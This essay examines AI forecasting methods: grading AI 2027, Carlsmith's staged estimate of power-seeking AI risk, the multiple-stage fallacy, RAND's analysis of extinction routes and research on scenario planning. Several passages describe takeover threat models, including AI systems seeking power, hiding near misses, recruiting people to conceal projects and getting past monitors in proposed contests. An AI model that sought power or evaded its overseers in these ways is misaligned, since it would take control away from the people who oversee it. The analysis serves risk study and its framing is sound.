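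In late 2026, AI is slightly behind the schedule in AI 2027. The section on coding automation in early 2026 was "very on-point" in the group's view, and the best Chinese models are about as far behind the American ones as predicted. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China has not centralised its projects and the leading American companies are less secure than the scenario assumed. AI 2027 predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo's own April median was a year later than that.

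### Two older forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story he posted in August 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. The website of *AI 2027* credits it with predicting chain-of-thought reasoning (AI systems working through problems in writing), $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. The website also says he got many things wrong, but doesn't list them.

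The claim about training costs is easy to grade. So is one of the misses, the prediction that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, since Meta's Cicero already played at a strong human level in 2022. But nobody can settle whether "the age of the AI assistant" dawned in 2026, another of the story's predictions. None of these predictions came with a probability, so they can't be given a Brier score. Kokotajlo says the story was almost entirely intuition, so his best-known success had no quantitative model behind it. One success can't show that intuition works better than modeling, but it is a reason not to judge a forecast by how much supporting material it includes.

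Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" by extending trends in computing power and software efficiency. He could count those in powers of ten, but he described ability by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. The step from more computing power to more schooling was therefore much less precise than the graphs suggested. His claims vary just as widely in how easily anyone can grade them:

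| Claim | Due | Is it specific enough to grade? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Yes, if companies report AI revenue separately |
| The largest training cluster uses about 1 gigawatt | 2026 | Yes |
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025–26 | Loosely; it seems right, but he named no test |
| Key AI secrets leak to China | 2025–26 | Hardly, since a successful theft may stay secret |
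| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | Only with a definition of "the work" |
| The US government runs an AGI project | 2027–28 | Mostly, though people could dispute what counts |

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than either of these. It gave enough dates and figures for its team to grade it after ten months, and its published code let an outsider find a curve that reached infinity from almost any starting point. The same precision made the weak parts harder to spot. In the table of inputs, a 10% that somebody chose looks as much like data as the 15 minutes that METR measured, a few rows above it.

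## Must a forecast about AI spell out every step to be believed?

A reader who doubts a story about AI can write down the steps it needs, give each one a probability and multiply. This uses the *chain rule*, which for three steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Longer chains work the same way, and their probabilities fall quickly. Five steps at 90% each leave a 59% chance that all five happen (0.9⁵). Some people use this method to argue that an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. Others object that it can make almost anything look unlikely, or that a forecaster doesn't need to know the steps.

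### Six premises and a 5% risk

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

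| Premise | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
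| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

A list like this helps people find where they disagree. For example, someone who expects early accidents to frighten governments into acting will give the fourth premise a lower probability. Carlsmith cites this possibility as one of his reasons for leaving a 35% chance that the premise is false.

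Small changes in the figures can change the total a lot, though. Raising each of the first five by about 15% (from 65% to 75%, say, and from 40% to 46%) would double the total to about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high inputs, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

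The 5% is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Trump's six stages

The *multiple-stage fallacy* is reaching too low a probability by splitting an event into many stages and multiplying badly chosen numbers. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes three mistakes that lead to it:

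1. People don't update enough on the earlier stages. They judge the third stage by what they believe today, when they should ask what they would believe after seeing the first two happen.
2. People avoid extreme numbers. If an event has a true probability of 90% and somebody splits it into 20 stages, each stage needs about 99.5%. A cautious person who gives each one 95% ends up at 36%.
3. People forget that there may be other routes, so that not every stage on the list has to happen.

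Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Getting that far had shown that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. Silver needed to imagine that stronger candidate when he estimated the last two stages, but he probably pictured the Trump of August. The market price implied something like 80% for one stage and 90% for the other, figures that would have sounded overconfident in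 advance.

The third mistake also appears here, according to Arbital, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, leaving nothing to decide in the sixth stage. Yudkowsky doesn't think other routes mattered much in this case.

Together these mistakes explain only part of the miss. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used 75% for the last two combined, he would have got

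0.5⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 4.7%.

That is three times his estimate but still low. The comparison is also a little unfair to him, because traders in March knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also how easily he had done it and who was left to oppose him.

Silver himself thought the biggest problem was that he had turned "subjective odds" into percentages without a formal statistical model, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. He had avoided a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which leaves few past contests to learn from. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) argues that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver went beyond them. If so, better data would have helped more than a better way of multiplying probabilities.

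### The rule is true, but the inputs may be wrong

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct probability that every stage happens. Calling this method a fallacy can encourage people to dismiss any estimate that has stages, without finding a mistake in it. Several readers made this complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

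The complaint was partly about how Yudkowsky had treated the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.) Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote, and that he knew of no other route to revival worth counting. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating the estimate how high it would have to be for him to sign up.

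Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine having already seen the earlier steps succeed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post shows why. Kaufman's figures imply only about a 3% chance that everything would go well through the end of storage. If it did, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which should also raise the odds of most of the later steps.

Staged estimates do work in some fields. Kaufman's example is the conversion funnel, in which a business such as an online shop estimates how many visitors will look at a product, how many of those will put it in their basket, and how many of those will pay. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

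It probably works so well because the shop has thousands of past customers and can count what share of people with a full basket go on to pay. That share is already a conditional probability, so the shop doesn't have to guess it. Forecasters have no past cases of AI doing a trillion dollars of damage from which to count how often humanity then lost power.

Carlsmith tried to guard against the fallacy by rewording his argument with three premises instead of six, and he got about the same answer (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 4.6%). He admits that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to the longer version. He also warns that a short list of premises can hide how many things must all be true, just as a long list can exaggerate it.

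In 2023, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) provided a better check by giving probabilities for each of the same six premises and for all six being true. Their median figures for the premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. The gap is in the direction the fallacy would produce, but it isn't proof, because the medians for six separate questions don't have to multiply to the median for all six together.

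The multiple-stage fallacy is a much weaker explanation for why some people are far more worried than Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares puts the risk at 77% and suspects that even this is slightly too low because of the fallacy. But he thinks the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% must come largely from real disagreements about AI. To reach 77% with six premises, a forecaster would have to give them an average probability of about 96%, while Carlsmith's average about 61% (both geometric means).

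### Did he condition or didn't he?

It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone has made the mistake. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A reviewer who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

| Way out (if the earlier ones fail) | Chance that it works |
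| --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| They turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, which gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog considers even this an insane risk. He had read about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ways out had failed.

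Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that saying so isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog also wanted to take "the outside view on each step", which roughly means relying on general uncertainty about controversial claims. Harms thinks this makes no sense several steps into a specific imagined world. He adds that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as AI gradually displacing people, or people using an obedient AI to build a bioweapon, which Bentham's Bulldog had counted separately at 8%.

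The middle three stages show how much this could matter. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is hard, so other methods should look less promising too. An AI that remained unsafe despite both might also be good at hiding its near misses. If these considerations lowered the third figure from 70% to 40% and the fourth from 60% to 40%, the risk would triple to about 7.8%. Bentham's Bulldog may have already lowered his 70% and 60% for these reasons, but readers can't tell from the figures.

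### Making a disaster look likely

The same methods can also raise a probability. Harms gives a deliberately silly example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Even with a 99% chance of surviving each year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred, so the probability that it doesn't survive is 63%.

Lists of alternative routes have a similar weakness. Suppose there are ten routes to some disaster and each has a true probability of 1%. The total can't exceed 10%. Someone who is reluctant to write down anything below 4% will get 40% by adding them up. (This is a separate problem from the experiments in which merely listing an event's causes changed how likely people thought it was.)

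The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster treats as needing everything to go its way. If catastrophe needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 33%, but if survival needs five such things, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland makes this kind of complaint about Carlsmith's list. Carlsmith frames the question as whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe, while Lifland would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates.

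Neither framing is more correct, and with the right inputs they must agree. Trying both is useful because a forecaster who gets 33% from one and 67% from the other learns that some of the inputs are wrong.

### Two routes to a stolen AI

An invented example shows these mistakes together. We want to estimate the probability that a foreign government will steal a leading AI model. Its hackers would have to break into the company's network, reach the model and copy it out unnoticed. We don't know whether the company's security is lax or tight, and we give each a 50% chance. Each step works 90% of the time if security is lax and 10% of the time if it is tight.

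Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But the steps have a common cause. If the hackers get into the network, the security is probably lax, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If that works too, the chance of the third is 89%:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%.

Taking the two cases separately gives the same answer, (0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 36.5%.

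The government could also bribe an employee to hand over the model. This has a 40% chance of working if security is lax and 10% if it is tight, or 25% overall. Adding the two routes gives 61.5%, but that counts the futures in which both would work twice. There are many such futures (14.6%), because both routes are much easier at a lax company. The correct total is

36.5% + 25% − 14.6% = 46.9%.

| What the forecaster does | Answer |
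| --- | --- |
| Multiplies 50% three times and forgets the employee | 12.5% |
| Updates after each step but forgets the employee | 36.5% |
| Updates correctly but adds the routes without subtracting the overlap | 61.5% |
| Updates correctly and subtracts the overlap | 46.9% |

All four forecasters could agree on how likely each step is at a company with lax security and at one with tight security. By looking for the common cause, they also find out what to investigate. An audit that found lax security would raise the probability of a theft to about 84%, and one that found tight security would lower it to about 10%. They would learn more from such an audit than from arguing about each step separately.

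### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some people who expect superintelligence to end in disaster think the search for steps is a distraction. If a beginner plays the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, everyone knows Carlsen will win, even though nobody can say which moves will decide the game. They argue that people facing a hostile superintelligence would be in the beginner's position.

The reasoning is sound for chess. Suppose Carlsen has three equally good moves at each of 30 turns. Any particular sequence of his moves then has a probability of about 1 in 200 trillion (1/3³⁰), but he wins with all of them. His probability of winning is the sum of the probabilities of all the winning sequences, so it can be close to 1 even if each sequence is very improbable.

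Chess players can even put a number on the result. The Elo rating system converts a lead of d points into the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames.

A forecast based on players' ratings doesn't need to spell out every step, because the ratings come from a huge number of finished games, all played under the same rules. Superintelligence has no such record. The nearest thing may be the history of other species. Carlsmith discusses the argument that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. He calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than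 mice, but the fate of mice was never in chimpanzees' hands. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

Another difference is that chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI would start without an army or a power station of its own. Even a grandmaster will lose to a decent club player after giving away enough pieces. This difference is easy to miss if intelligence is defined to include the ability to achieve goals in almost any environment. A superintelligence in that sense would beat humanity more or less by definition, but whether anyone could build one would remain an open question. If superintelligence only means being much better than people at cognitive tasks, the claim that this is enough to win still needs an argument.

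### "How exactly?"

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think AI safety researchers haven't done that work. They complain that accounts of losing control of AI are mostly "vague and *a priori*". Such accounts show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give little guidance on what to do. For instance, researchers warn that an AI's goals could clash with human interests, without specifying how the AI would then cause large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar think this lets readers conclude that the world can wait for clearer signs of danger.

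Arguments about particular routes to catastrophe also tend to repeat without being settled. One person suggests that AI could kill everyone with nanobots, another explains why nanobots wouldn't work, and the first replies that this misses the point. That reply looks like the habit Yudkowsky criticises in vague plans for aligning AI, whose proponents imagine a different AI for each objection.

Forecasters of disaster can fairly reply that a disaster needs only one route to work, while a plan has to survive every objection in a single version. But each route that critics rule out should still lower the forecaster's probability by the amount it contributed. If the probability never falls, the forecast is based on something other than those routes, and the forecaster should say what.

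How much the missing steps matter also depends on what the audience can do about the outcome. A beginner who knows only that Carlsen will win can refuse to play. Similarly, a credible forecast that superintelligence would somehow defeat humanity could justify not building it. But the forecast wouldn't be enough for a health ministry to decide whether to buy vaccines, or for a regulator to decide which factories to inspect.

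### RAND's three routes to extinction

Researchers at RAND studied how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and excluded disasters with survivors who could rebuild the species.

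| Route | What the team found |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive |
| Pandemic | A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive. Several pathogens together could kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

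The team also concluded that the AI would fail unless it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help and to hide what it was doing, and kept operating after society collapsed.

Vermeer emphasises how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction, and says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But when the team put its scepticism aside and looked for ways AI could do it, it found two that it couldn't rule out. Vermeer accepts that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone one day.

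An AI clever enough to persuade people to hide a secret project for years could probably also get control of a chemical plant. The team therefore avoided the mistake from the hacking example by not multiplying a 10% chance for each of the four requirements to get a risk of 1 in 10,000.

Working through the routes revealed a specific danger, which the chess argument can't do. Few readers of "AI kills everyone" would have thought of the few hundred megatons of gas, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make every year. Vermeer recommends restricting such gases, cutting the number of nuclear weapons and watching more closely for pandemics. All three measures would also reduce other risks.

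Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the means hardly matter once people have lost control. AI systems in charge could make one part of the population kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. Nor would there be any hurry, because the AI would have billions of years. Leaving aside cases in which AI causes extinction without first taking control, the dispute is about the two factors in

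P(extinction) = P(AI takes control) × P(extinction given that it does).

The Observatory holds that an AI that had taken control and wanted people dead would almost certainly succeed. If so, the second factor depends mainly on the AI's goals, and the calculations about warheads and pathogens add little. That seems right, but the first factor then needs the detail, because someone still has to explain how an AI would gain control of armies and governments that are trying to stop it. Two of RAND's four requirements, human helpers and control of physical systems, concern much the same problem.

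The choice of outcome also matters. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires humanity to lose power permanently, which could happen without anyone dying. RAND's finding that some people would survive a nuclear war therefore has little bearing on his estimate.

### What would make a forecast without a path credible?

People are right to believe some forecasts about the distant future even though nobody can describe in detail how they will come true. Carlsmith gives the examples of a bigger economy and a hotter climate. Both forecasts rest on long records, and the climate forecast also rests on well-tested physics. He is more wary of his own argument because it describes "a very specific way things could go", and he has a general sense that such visions usually turn out to be wrong.

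For AI, the closest substitute for a chess rating would be a record of contests between AI systems and human defenders. Researchers could have AI systems try to get past guards, monitors and locked-down computers in many settings, and vary the size of each side's advantage. The argument from chess would gain a lot of support if the more capable systems nearly always won, often by methods the defenders hadn't foreseen, and would lose support if those systems stopped winning whenever people kept control of the hardware. Nobody could safely run such a test with a superintelligence, so the researchers would also have to show that the results follow a steady trend as the AI's advantage grows.

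Forecasters could also test directly whether the routes are interchangeable. Carlsen's opponents don't get far by blocking one attack, since he finds another. If an AI system's success rate barely fell after defenders closed the route it had used last time, forecasters would have good reason to say that the particular route doesn't matter. If it fell sharply, they would need to discuss the routes one by one.

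A forecast could also rest on a general model instead of a step-by-step account. An ecologist can sometimes predict from rates of growth and competition that one species will displace another, without knowing which animals will starve first. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models of populations and ecosystems. Indicators like these would be more convincing if they had first predicted something smaller, such as which AI systems would crowd out others.

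Whatever the evidence, forecasters need to say beforehand how it would change their minds, because "AI will defeat us somehow" is compatible with any number of quiet years. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the forecast is right) / P(result if it is wrong).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Before a series of contests, the forecaster says that AI systems have an 80% chance of winning most of them if a superintelligence would defeat humanity, and a 20% chance if it wouldn't. If the systems win most of the contests, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If they don't, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

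## Do scenarios improve forecasts or mainly make them persuasive?

A forecast can be credible without describing the steps leading to the outcome, but writing them out might still make it more accurate. Governments have planned with scenarios since the 1950s. The most famous success is Shell, which was already using them when oil prices jumped in 1973. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario planning by 1981. The researchers looked for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

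Paul Schoemaker, who wrote the most cited articles on scenario planning, has called the evidence that it is useful "anecdotal". The anecdotes also conflict. In *Scenarios*, Molitor (2009) wrote that after some 50 years in forecasting he couldn't recall a single scenario exercise worth the time and effort.

### Winning acceptance for a forecast

Gregory and Duran (2001) treat scenarios as a way to get people to accept a forecast. This relies on the finding that people think an event is more likely after imagining it. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, list the same effect among the problems with using scenarios.

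A persuasive scenario is useful if the forecast is good. Engineers who know that a dam is weak may need a story about the flood before anyone pays for repairs. But the story would be just as persuasive if the engineers were wrong, so persuading people is no evidence that the forecast is accurate.

In 2008, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University and David Keith argued that detailed storylines do harm even among specialists. They were writing about projections of energy use and carbon emissions decades ahead, and earlier projections of this kind had been overconfident. They argued that detail makes a storyline more convincing and also makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome, so they expected scenarios to leave planners with too narrow a range of possible futures.

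They proposed projections tailored to particular decision makers. For example, a company choosing between a coal and a gas power station mainly needs to know how likely carbon prices are to rise enough to make coal unprofitable. It couldn't learn that from four stories about the world economy or from a single-number forecast. Morgan (2013), in *Needed*, calls such deterministic forecasts "often close to meaningless".

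### Canada's futures add up to 158%

In scenario exercises, Philip Tetlock asked the political experts he studied for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercises. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158%.

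The Tel Aviv physicians' estimates for their heart patient added up to even more, but each physician had judged only one outcome. Tetlock's experts each judged several outcomes and contradicted themselves. As they worked through increasingly specific stories, in which Quebec left Canada and Alberta considered joining the United States, they found it hard to keep the other possibilities in mind.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* adds that more detail made the problem worse, and that stories about change inflated the probabilities more than stories in which things stayed the same. This matters because it means that nobody can repair the estimates just by scaling them down to 100%. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert gives 70% to staying together and a total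 of 88% to the various ways of breaking up. Dividing both by 1.58 gives

staying together: 70 / 158 ≈ 44%

breaking up: 88 / 158 ≈ 56%.

The numbers in this invented example are now consistent, but the estimated chance of a break-up has more than doubled. Since Canada did not break up, the expert's Brier score would have worsened from about 0.06 to 0.31.

Working through scenarios led Tetlock's experts to raise their probabilities for events that never happened, though LeCompte describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited. The exercise most damaged the forecasts of those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory. But foxes took the odd scenarios seriously, particularly in their own speciality, while hedgehogs dismissed them.

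### Do several scenarios make people less sure?

Wright and Goodwin suggest that using several scenarios with different chains of causes might reduce overconfidence in any one of them. Schoemaker (1993) had some success with this in *Multiple scenario development*. After using scenarios, his MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margins and market share. He thinks scenarios use one bias to counteract another. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a detailed story makes an extreme future believable enough to include.

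This works only if people believe the story. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that asking people why something extreme might happen could narrow their ranges, because they did not find their own reasons believable.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seem to have found the opposite of his main result. They gave 186 students no scenario, one scenario or two, and asked them to forecast things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made students more confident in their forecasts, and reading two that conflicted did not make them less confident than reading one.

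The two results may be compatible, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek also asked how confident people felt. Someone who widens a forecast of world population from 9–10 billion to 8–12 billion can reasonably feel surer of it, since the wider range is more likely to contain the answer. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were.

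Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people making real decisions, in workshops where executives, transport planners and other experts judged possible investments in American roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. At one port, average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 before the workshop to 0.814 after the experts had considered several scenarios, but 69.5% of their judgements changed in some way.

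After working with one scenario, experts became keener on investments that did well in it and less keen on those that did badly. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so which scenario an expert got was no evidence about the future. An expert could come to favour a bigger port just because they were assigned the scenario in which trade boomed. However, the workshops had no control group, so some opinions might have changed after a day of discussion without any scenarios.

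Scenarios can also make forecasts worse, as Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*. They showed 68 business students graphs of artificial weekly demand for six phones and tablets. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario, in either mild or strong versions. The students said how likely demand was to fall within 5% of their forecast, which lets us work out how much variation they expected.

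| | Average error (units) | Expected variation, steadier products | Expected variation, noisier products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 | 13.1 | 27.7 |
| True value | – | 12.5 | 25.0 |

The scenarios increased the average error by around 40% and had no noticeable effect on overconfidence. All three groups expected far too little variation in demand (measured by its standard deviation), and they hardly distinguished products with steady demand from those with noisy demand.

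Goodwin and colleagues think the students treated the latest week's demand as a sign of which scenario was coming true. In their view, students who had just seen demand rise believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one. Readers of AI scenarios could do the same after an impressive or disappointing new model. The comparison is imperfect because AI progress is not random variation around a fixed level, so a recent jump may be real evidence of a trend.

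Seeing opposite scenarios side by side can also change how people interpret each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments, on product demand and a stock market index, in which adding an opposing scenario made people's forecasts more extreme. That is a mistake if each scenario describes a separate future, because describing a best case doesn't change what would happen in the worst case.

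### Training people to think in scenarios

The best evidence that scenarios can improve forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The table shows the average Brier scores in the first year for people who worked alone. This version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

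| Training | Forecasts in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Over the first year, people given scenario training forecast better than those given none, and people given probability training did better still. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a course of less than an hour on reducing biases improved accuracy by 6–11% across four years of tournaments.

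Scenarios had hurt Tetlock's experts, but they may have helped here because Tetlock was one of the researchers and the course warned people about the errors he had found. It told them not to overpredict change and not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. It also taught them to use decision trees and consider more possibilities. Nobody can tell from this experiment which part helped, and the stories may have contributed less than the warnings. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of superintelligence in 2040.

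### Testing a policy against several futures

Many users of scenarios would say accuracy is the wrong standard, because they want to find out whether a plan would survive futures they don't expect. The OTexts forecasting textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* says that each scenario-based forecast may be improbable. In the final step of the usual method, as Wright and Goodwin describe it, an organisation checks each of its strategies against every scenario and redesigns those that work in only a few.

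Some evidence suggests that this changes decisions in the intended way. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of uncertainties. This seems to be mostly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experts in the transport workshops also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments.

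The Government Office for Science built its five AI scenarios for this purpose. The stories leave out any new British policy so that officials can add their own and see what happens. For the first set, in 2023, the office took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses the same basic method with six uncertainties.

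Choosing scenarios for diversity makes sense when testing policies, but the number of scenarios with a given outcome then doesn't measure how likely that outcome is. In the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Treating the five scenarios as equally likely gives take-off a 20% chance, while treating the three rates of progress as equally likely raises it to 33% without any new evidence.

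The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) selected another set of scenarios from the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions. CFG left out the case where powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more for policy. That is a good reason to give officials more practice with misuse, but readers who treat the set as a forecast will overestimate the danger.

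Officials still need some idea of how likely each scenario is when no policy is best in all of them. Suppose a government can fund a large, fixed retraining programme or a smaller one that it can easily change. The figures below are invented measures of how much each programme would help.

| | AI progress slows | AI takes off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed programme | 10 | 0 |
| Flexible programme | 6 | 5 |

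If the chance of take-off is p and these are the only two possibilities, the fixed programme is better on average when

10(1 − p) > 6(1 − p) + 5p,

which means when p is below 4/9, or about 44%. An official who chooses the flexible programme without discussing probabilities is either assuming that take-off is more likely than that or paying extra to avoid the worst outcome. Both can be reasonable, but the scenarios don't show which one the official is doing.

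Scenarios can still reveal weaknesses that matter even when the scenario itself is very unlikely. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) gives the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the US. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Fixing those problems would help in any large epidemic.

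They also take a warning about the Cold War from Nancy Kanwisher. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it led the US to keep its weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. A scenario can therefore affect policy as if it were likely, even when it comes without a probability.

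### One draw from a wide range of futures

Defenders of *AI 2027* and similar stories often make a different argument, that the stories are a way to communicate forecasts. A forecaster may have in mind a huge range of possible futures, with many uncertain quantities that affect one another. This is hard to explain to a newcomer, so the forecaster writes up one of those futures as an example. People who explain AI risk to outsiders report that listeners often ask for a concrete story of how AI could take over.

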